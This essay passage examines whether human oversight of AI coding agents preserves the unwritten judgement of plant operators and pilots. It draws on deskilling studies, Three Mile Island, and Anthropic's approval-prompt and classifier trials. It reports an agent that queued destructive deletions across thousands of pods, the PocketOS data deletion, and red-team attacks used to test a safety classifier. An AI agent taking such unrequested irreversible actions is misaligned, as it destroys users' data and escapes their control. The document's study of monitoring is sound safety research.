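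Two smaller pieces of evidence are more encouraging. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study a "reassuring signal", although Pedersen and colleagues note that the doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI performed better later. That counts against the idea that newcomers taught with AI never learn, though six doctors is a very small sample.

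In all of these studies, the doctor still held the instrument and inspected the bowel. A person who hands a whole task to an agent gives up much more of the practice.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn a new tool when AI helps them use it. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two short tasks with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 4.15 points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

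The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the unassisted programmers running into more errors and having to resolve them alone, which is presumably also how panel operators learn the ways their plants fail.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their work averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

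Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the quiz measured what people had failed to learn. *Agents That Teach* (2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence of skill atrophy, the gradual decline of abilities that people no longer practise. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chat assistants because users spend less time thinking about what to ask, but they did not test an agent.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, but it measured something closer to losing track of the code than to losing skill. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent worked faster and more accurately, but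 they did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 of a standard deviation. Nobody had told the students beforehand that there would be questions.

All the students then had to extend their code with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from a better version. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of that first version, the former agent users did worse. This adjustment is questionable because the agent had produced the better version, but the comprehension result does not depend on it.

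Students with more background knowledge understood their code better in both groups. But in the group that used the agent, their websites were no more accurate than those of novices. A manager could not have told from the finished websites which of these students were able to take over from the agent.

Studies of other learners suggest that the effect depends on whether AI replaces practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of about a thousand secondary-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised marks on mathematics practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered marks on a later unaided exam by 17 per cent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was doing their practice for them improved more slowly, except for those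 linked to the teams for two elite contests. This study is observational and infers how people used AI from the traces they left.

None of these studies followed experienced developers to see whether their skills declined as they handed work to agents. Surveys suggest that developers are practising less. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 95 professional engineers answered questionnaires six months apart. Most thought they were spending less time on the development tasks in the survey, with the steepest fall in writing code. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they used a debugger less and broke large problems into parts less often. But it is unclear whether breaking problems into parts is an important skill for someone who directs an AI.

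Bainbridge's worry about successors now has a counterpart in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, warns that organisations that stop hiring junior developers will have no senior ones in five to ten years. This forecast assumes that senior developers will still need what juniors now learn by writing code.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. These abilities weaken in people who use automation heavily, because they get less practice at looking for evidence, doubting conclusions and working things out. Their approvals then depend more on superficial features, such as a fluent explanation. If companies use those approvals to train agents, the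 agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

Mitchell and colleagues rely on existing evidence and report no new experiment. They cite research on deskilling and critical thinking, the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers, developers' own complaints of boredom, and a study that recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. They call the brain study initial evidence. Most of this research concerns people who use AI to do a task. They describe no study that follows people overseeing agents for months and counts the errors those people miss. The claim that oversight itself does the damage is therefore an inference. The feedback through training is also an inference, and they present it as a possibility.

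The inference also treats overseeing a task as if it meant no longer doing it. People lose practice because they stop doing a task, but a developer can write code in the morning and review an agent's code in the afternoon. If overseers lose skill because they give up the task, an organisation can protect their skill by having them do some of the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and following a long plan as it runs is much more demanding. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not show that adaptation will fail. People may also gain new skills. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, compares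 directing a group of agents to leading a team, a skill most people have to learn and few companies teach to those they put in charge of agents.

Other critics expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a reader needs judgement to use an explanation, and that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as Magentic-UI's new display sometimes did.

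To people who think agents will eventually be so well aligned with human wishes that nobody will need to watch them, they also reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that regulations require oversight now. They add that training on users' preferences alone will not produce such agents, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers. This is a good case for maintaining oversight of present agents, but it leaves open which skills will still be worth maintaining if agents become much more reliable.

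### Manual work, simulators, rotation and pauses

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. This helps keep their skill from fading and brings them up to date on the state of the plant. Some operators seem to want manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

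The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that office workers regularly do some work without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. A developer, for example, might fix one fault a week without AI. Occasional practice may not be enough, because the Polish doctors in the endoscopy studies got worse results without AI even though they were still doing some examinations unaided. Nobody has established how much unaided work is needed.

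Bainbridge recommended simulators where manual control would be too risky or expensive. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general strategies, for instance by using rare events that only the trainer knows about.

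ShadowBox is a similar method for training judgement. At key points in a scenario, trainees rank the possible actions, goals or pieces of information and compare their answers with those of experts. Chemical Processing's *Military training technique improves operator performance* reports a test by Joseph Borders and Klein on a realistic simulator of an ethylene plant. Operators completed scenarios faster after the training and were 26 per cent better at identifying the root cause of the problem. The test does not show how long the benefit lasts in a working plant. Software teams could try something similar with little effort, by restoring an old version of their code that contains a fault they have since found and asking a developer to find it unaided.

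Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Working unassisted would give them practice. Moving between tasks mainly relieves fatigue, and may make people more likely to lose track of what the agent has been doing, because each newcomer has to catch up.

A deliberate pause might require a reviewer to record a decision before seeing the agent's, or to state what evidence would change their mind before approving an action. This can make people use knowledge they already have, but it can't supply what they never learned. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on people's own thinking reduced how much of it they left to AI assistants, so design can counter deskilling to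 some extent.

Newcomers may learn better if they do the task themselves while the AI coaches them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 of a standard deviation on most measures.

No one appears to have tested whether simulator training, rotation, regular manual work or deliberate pauses preserve the skill of people who oversee agents. The existing evidence comes from plant operators, learners and users of chat assistants. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and a trial could measure skill the same way. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, so researchers running the trial would need to reveal the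 planted errors afterwards. They could then compare, over months, reviewers who regularly do the task by hand with reviewers who never do.

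## The argument that AI oversight drops these functions, and the objections

Simulator sessions and regular manual work cost money, and an organisation has reason to pay for them only if the people who oversee its AI agents need the skills they preserve. The argument that they do, and that current oversight loses something valuable by dropping the unwritten work, has five premises:

1. Operators of automated plants do a great deal of unwritten work.
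2. This work makes the plants safer.
3. The designs for overseeing AI agents reproduce only the written part of the operators' job.
4. Nothing else supplies the unwritten part.
5. The loss causes harm.

Passi and Singh defend a claim close to the one about designs, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that current oversight leaves people less able to prevent harm. The conclusion depends on all five premises, so a serious fault in any of them would defeat it.

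### How general the field evidence is

Most of the direct evidence that operators do unwritten work comes from a few nuclear control rooms, several with old equipment, and the Brazilian researchers chose to study disruptions. A sceptic could add that the definition of unwritten work is too broad, because almost anything a person does at work goes beyond the manual in some way.

Aviation has far more data. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4 per cent of the flights fully complied with the published arrival procedures, which set the path and heights for the descent. This shows how far practice can differ from the written procedure, but not that the deviations protected anybody. Some pilots may have been avoiding storms,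 but the report does not establish the reasons.

Their own work answers the complaint about the definition better. They interviewed pilots and control-tower staff, who gave specific examples of preventing problems, and then looked for similar actions in flight recordings. In one recording, a pilot reset the aircraft's speed early and so avoided flying too fast at 1,000 feet. Such an action is more than a trivial addition to the manual because it keeps the aircraft from crossing a limit. The interviewees also explained that these actions rarely appear in safety reports because they saw adapting to routine disturbances as simply doing their job. Pilots are not plant operators, but the finding makes it less likely that unwritten work is peculiar to a few old control rooms.

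### Whether the work makes plants safer

Field studies rarely show what would have happened if the operators had done only what the documents required. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by the pilots' union ALPA, uses a calculation to try to get round this. From 2007 to 2016, about 629,000 jet flights worldwide ended safely for each one that ended in an accident. Observers have found that pilots step in to manage a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, or about 126,000 flights per accident. According to Holbrook and Null, human error has played a part in up to 80 per cent of accidents. Dividing by 0.8 gives roughly 157,000 interventions for each accident to which human error contributed.

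ALPA concludes that pilots create safety every day. But not every intervention prevents an accident. Many malfunctions are presumably minor, and pilots deal with many of them by following a checklist, which is written work. The union also has an interest in keeping pilots in the cockpit. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much depends on the share of interventions that prevent an accident, which nobody knows. If the share were one in a thousand, pilots would have prevented about 157 accidents for each one to which human error contributed. If it were one in a million, they would have prevented fewer accidents than human error contributed to.

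A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 provides better evidence about a single case. It damaged about 1,600 cables, and Thompson reports in slides for the NRC that one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the operators lowered the pressure in the reactor so that a condensate booster pump, which normally had another job, could push water into it. The water fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet above it. With the emergency cooling systems out and the level falling, it is hard to see what else would have kept the fuel covered. NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) concludes that only creative action by the operators prevented damage to the reactor.

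Judgement at the same plant also prolonged the fire. Peter Crane, a retired NRC employee, recalled in a comment on that article that the local fire department wanted to use water, but the plant's staff resisted because they believed nobody should put water on an electrical fire. Once they gave in, the fire was soon out. Crane's memory was 38 years old, but the article also says that using water early would have greatly shortened the fire. The belief extended beyond the plant's staff, since regulators had encouraged the industry to install carbon dioxide systems rather than water systems.

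### Three Mile Island

The strongest case against trusting operators' judgement is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor shut down automatically after losing the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, so coolant escaped. The emergency injection system automatically began replacing the lost water, but the operators cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection system alone.

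The operators had reasons for what they did. A light on the panel showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and they took it to mean that the valve was shut. The water level was high in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant, and they had learned to worry about filling the system completely. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to separate the important ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

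The accident may therefore not count against unwritten work. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan argues that the crew followed its training. Derivan was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open there in almost the same way. Operators there also interfered with the injection, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. If Derivan is right, the written work was at fault, because the training prepared crews for the wrong danger.

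This defence covers only part of what happened. The commission also found that the crew did not heed other signs that the valve was open, although the accident lasted for hours and they had time to look. Noticing such signs is what unwritten work is supposed to achieve. The more limited lesson is that people who are free to override an automatic system will sometimes override one that is right, particularly when they misunderstand the state of the plant. The Three Mile Island crew thought they had too much water when they had too little, whereas the Browns Ferry operators could see that their cooling was failing.

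Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer and at another power company, and an official at the NRC, had each warned about the danger more than a year before the accident, but nobody sent the plants clear instructions. One of the plant's operators had complained about the control room in 1978, and the company did nothing. Unwritten work of this kind makes a plant safer only if somebody with authority acts on it.

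These cases show that operators' judgement can save or wreck a plant. The argument depends on the average effect of that judgement, which the cases do not establish.

### What the designs leave room for

The claim that oversight designs for AI agents copy only the written part of the job is exaggerated. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as comparison with benchmarks, but under their definition of oversight, people can also intervene when "professional judgment" indicates a risk. They also expect front-line staff to communicate with developers. A plant's job description might include similar provisions, though.

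People who oversee AI also add unwritten work. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI model's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Without being told to, others worked out where the AI was weak and searched for points it had awarded wrongly, or concentrated on borderline cases where fairness was at stake. This resembles active monitoring, since they used what they knew about the AI to decide where to look.

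The overseers in the workshops also wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities, more insight into how the AI made its decisions, a meaningful part in the work and a way to consult one another. An approval prompt provides almost none of this. Faas and colleagues studied small groups doing an unfamiliar task, so their findings cannot show what overseers do after a year in the job.

The premise holds in a weaker form. Most of the designs permit unwritten work but don't require it. They often don't provide the information it depends on, and they don't show when people stop doing it. An organisation could lose all of it without breaking a rule or seeing any change in its approval records.

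### Repairs to bad design

Some unwritten work should disappear, such as the half-hour that a Brazilian operator spent holding a key in place. Holbrook and colleagues observe that when operators make up for flaws in complex systems, they take on more work and pressure and are exposed to unpredicted results. On this view, the sensible response to most unwritten work is to improve the design until the work is no longer needed.

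Holbrook and colleagues instead conclude from the same observation that there will always be new gaps for people to fill, because a more complex system can get into more states that nobody anticipated. They argue this on general grounds and do not measure it. The argument is more convincing for AI agents than for a mature power station, because each user's request creates a new task, the user leaves some wishes about it unstated, and nobody has had years to correct the task's design.

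AI models may fill many of these gaps themselves. Anthropic describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that Claude Code's classifier had missed, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and how the company handled sensitive data. In a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

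The improvement came from facts that an experienced employee would know without looking them up. Much local knowledge can therefore be given to a machine, which applies it without getting tired. But Apollo had to find the failures first, and it was searching for malicious attacks, which Anthropic describes as worse than anything Claude would do unprompted. Somebody else still has to catch the dangers that AI reviewers miss outside a narrow task, and the 17 per cent of real cases of overstepping that a classifier let through. The claim that nothing does the unwritten work is too strong, and the share that remains probably shrinks with each generation of models.

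### How software differs from a plant

Three differences between software and a plant affect how much of the operators' work an overseer of agents needs to do.

Software keeps better records, which reduce the need for someone to be present. The records help less with judgement, because they may not include what the user wanted or why a file matters. Passi and Singh also warn that the written reasoning in such records can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

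Many software actions can be reversed, so noticing a problem early is often worth less than in a plant. At Browns Ferry, for example, the crew needed 15 hours to reach a stable state, according to Thompson. The plant comparison applies best to irreversible actions, which are also classifiers' main target.

The speed of AI agents makes the operators' methods harder to copy. The valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for more than two hours, long enough for somebody with a fresh view to work out what was wrong. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs running on shared computers, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, which a person who was only watching could hardly have done in time.

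People have to apply their knowledge before an agent takes fast and irreversible actions, when they decide what it is allowed to access, but for slow or reversible work they can apply it afterwards. In both cases, a person watching the agent as an operator watches a panel would have little to do, so the loss of that role is weak evidence that the oversight is worse.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

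A more direct objection is that the human check was so poor that there was little to lose. Anthropic tested this before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They approved or refused the agent's requests as usual, in an environment set up for the test. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

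Anthropic's figures are enough to fill in every combination of decisions:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89.0 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, made up of the 937 that the classifier blocked and 6 that only the testers blocked. Human approval therefore adds about 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's rate.

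A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers were not good at catching what the classifier missed. They blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only about 5 per cent of those it allowed. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier also looked less alarming to people.

The sum assumes that people would behave the same way with a classifier in place. They might take even less care if they knew software had already screened each command. But if only doubtful cases reached them, they would see far fewer prompts and might read those properly. The trial did not test either way of combining people with a classifier.

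### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues call it approval fatigue when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Consistent with this, testers in the trial blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Tiredness is only one possible cause. Someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next to be harmless and will spend less time on it. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even if tiredness is the cause, it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had barely begun approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Shorter sessions and enforced breaks would not have made this a good check.

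Mitchell and colleagues describe other causes that are present from the first prompt. Users have their own work to finish, so the same person wants an action done and must judge whether it is safe. People also make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and do not easily switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task. Mitchell and colleagues propose having somebody who gains nothing from the action approve it. They also propose letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, so that the reviewer makes fewer decisions and has more information for each.

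Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring whether reviewers are still paying attention. A reviewer's attention has probably lapsed if they spend less time on each decision while their approval rate stays the same, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reading any more carefully.

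### What the trial measures

The trial is good evidence against relying on approval prompts. It is much weaker evidence about experienced operators, because the testers had hardly any chance to do what such operators do. They were new to the project, so they had not chosen its settings or learned which of its files mattered, and they had no colleague to ask. The prompt also contained everything needed to recognise the danger, so the trial tested whether they read it.

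An experienced person is most useful when a command's text does not show the danger. A tester from outside PocketOS could have read the destructive command carefully and still approved it, because nothing in it showed that the volume held live customer data. A trial to test unwritten work would have to use developers' own projects and include commands that are dangerous only because of some local fact. Developers might do better in such a trial than in Anthropic's, or they might approve those commands too.

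The artificial setting could have affected the results in either direction. Testers who knew they were in a test environment may have assumed that nothing they approved could do harm. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The test commands were also easier to recognise than many real dangers. Anthropic's account of the trial gives no figure for how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

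Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, published the trial while announcing the new default, and reports in the same article that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. The dangerous commands were also presumably the kind the classifier is designed to block. Both are reasons to want an independent repeat of the trial, but a gap between 14 and 89 per cent is too wide for small design choices to explain.

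### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It sampled sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manual approval sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

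The people in this comparison, unlike those in the trial, were working on their own projects, so they could use whatever local knowledge they had. They still had the higher rate, which is a real problem for the view that people's familiarity with a project makes approval prompts a good safeguard.

But the comparison cannot show that the classifier caused the difference. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the users who chose it may have been more careful or had different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Many users had also written rules that let commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in the manual group may have come from commands that nobody looked at.

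Neither comparison separates experienced overseers from the rest. If a minority of users watch their agents closely and catch what others miss, an average across all users won't show it.

### Blame without control

Even if dropping unwritten work did not make agents more dangerous, it could harm the people who oversee them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

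Three Mile Island is Elish's first example. Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed it primarily to human error. An Associated Press report on the NRC's findings opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. Elish objects that the coverage passed over the designers, managers and regulators who had left the operators with misleading instruments, but does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. Elish extends the idea to self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

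Passi and Singh apply the term to users of AI agents, who may remain accountable for results while no longer knowing how the agent reached them. Approval prompts make this easy, because they leave a record that the user allowed the action. After 50 prompts, about 95 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. An employer who blamed one user for doing so would be punishing that person for a mistake almost everybody makes.

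This is a good reason not to rely on approval prompts, but it only partly supports the argument about unwritten work. The operators at Three Mile Island had a full operator's job and still took the blame. A classifier might even protect users from blame, since they would no longer have approved each action. But it wouldn't if their employer still held them responsible for the agent's actions without giving them the time or knowledge to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues warn against such arrangements, which give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

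### The missing incident data

To show that losing unwritten work causes accidents, researchers would need to compare similar agents under experienced overseers and under classifiers alone. No public incident data appear to include this comparison. Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions compares manual approval with auto mode but does not separate users by experience. The PocketOS deletion happened too fast for even an attentive overseer to stop, although someone who knew how much access the token gave might have moved or restricted it beforehand.

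Accident reports alone will not settle the question, because they leave out what people prevented. Holbrook and colleagues criticize aviation safety systems for collecting a great deal of information about errors and very little about successes. Similarly, when a developer stops an AI agent because something looks wrong, the log may show the interruption, but not what the developer noticed or what the agent would have done next.

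Useful data would cover both the accidents and these interruptions, including the reasons for the interruptions. For each accident, investigators would ask whether there was any sign beforehand, who could have recognised it and whether that person was in a position to see it. They would also need the total number of sessions under each kind of oversight to calculate rates. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents require access to the relevant records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. These measures would supply some of the data.

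Researchers could get an answer sooner from AI agents than from aviation. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that in a system with one fatal accident in ten million operations, a safety measure can take up to six years to show an effect in the accident record. People run enormous numbers of agent sessions, and small failures are common enough to count. But companies replace their models every few months, so researchers would have to compare the two kinds of oversight over the same period and with the same model.
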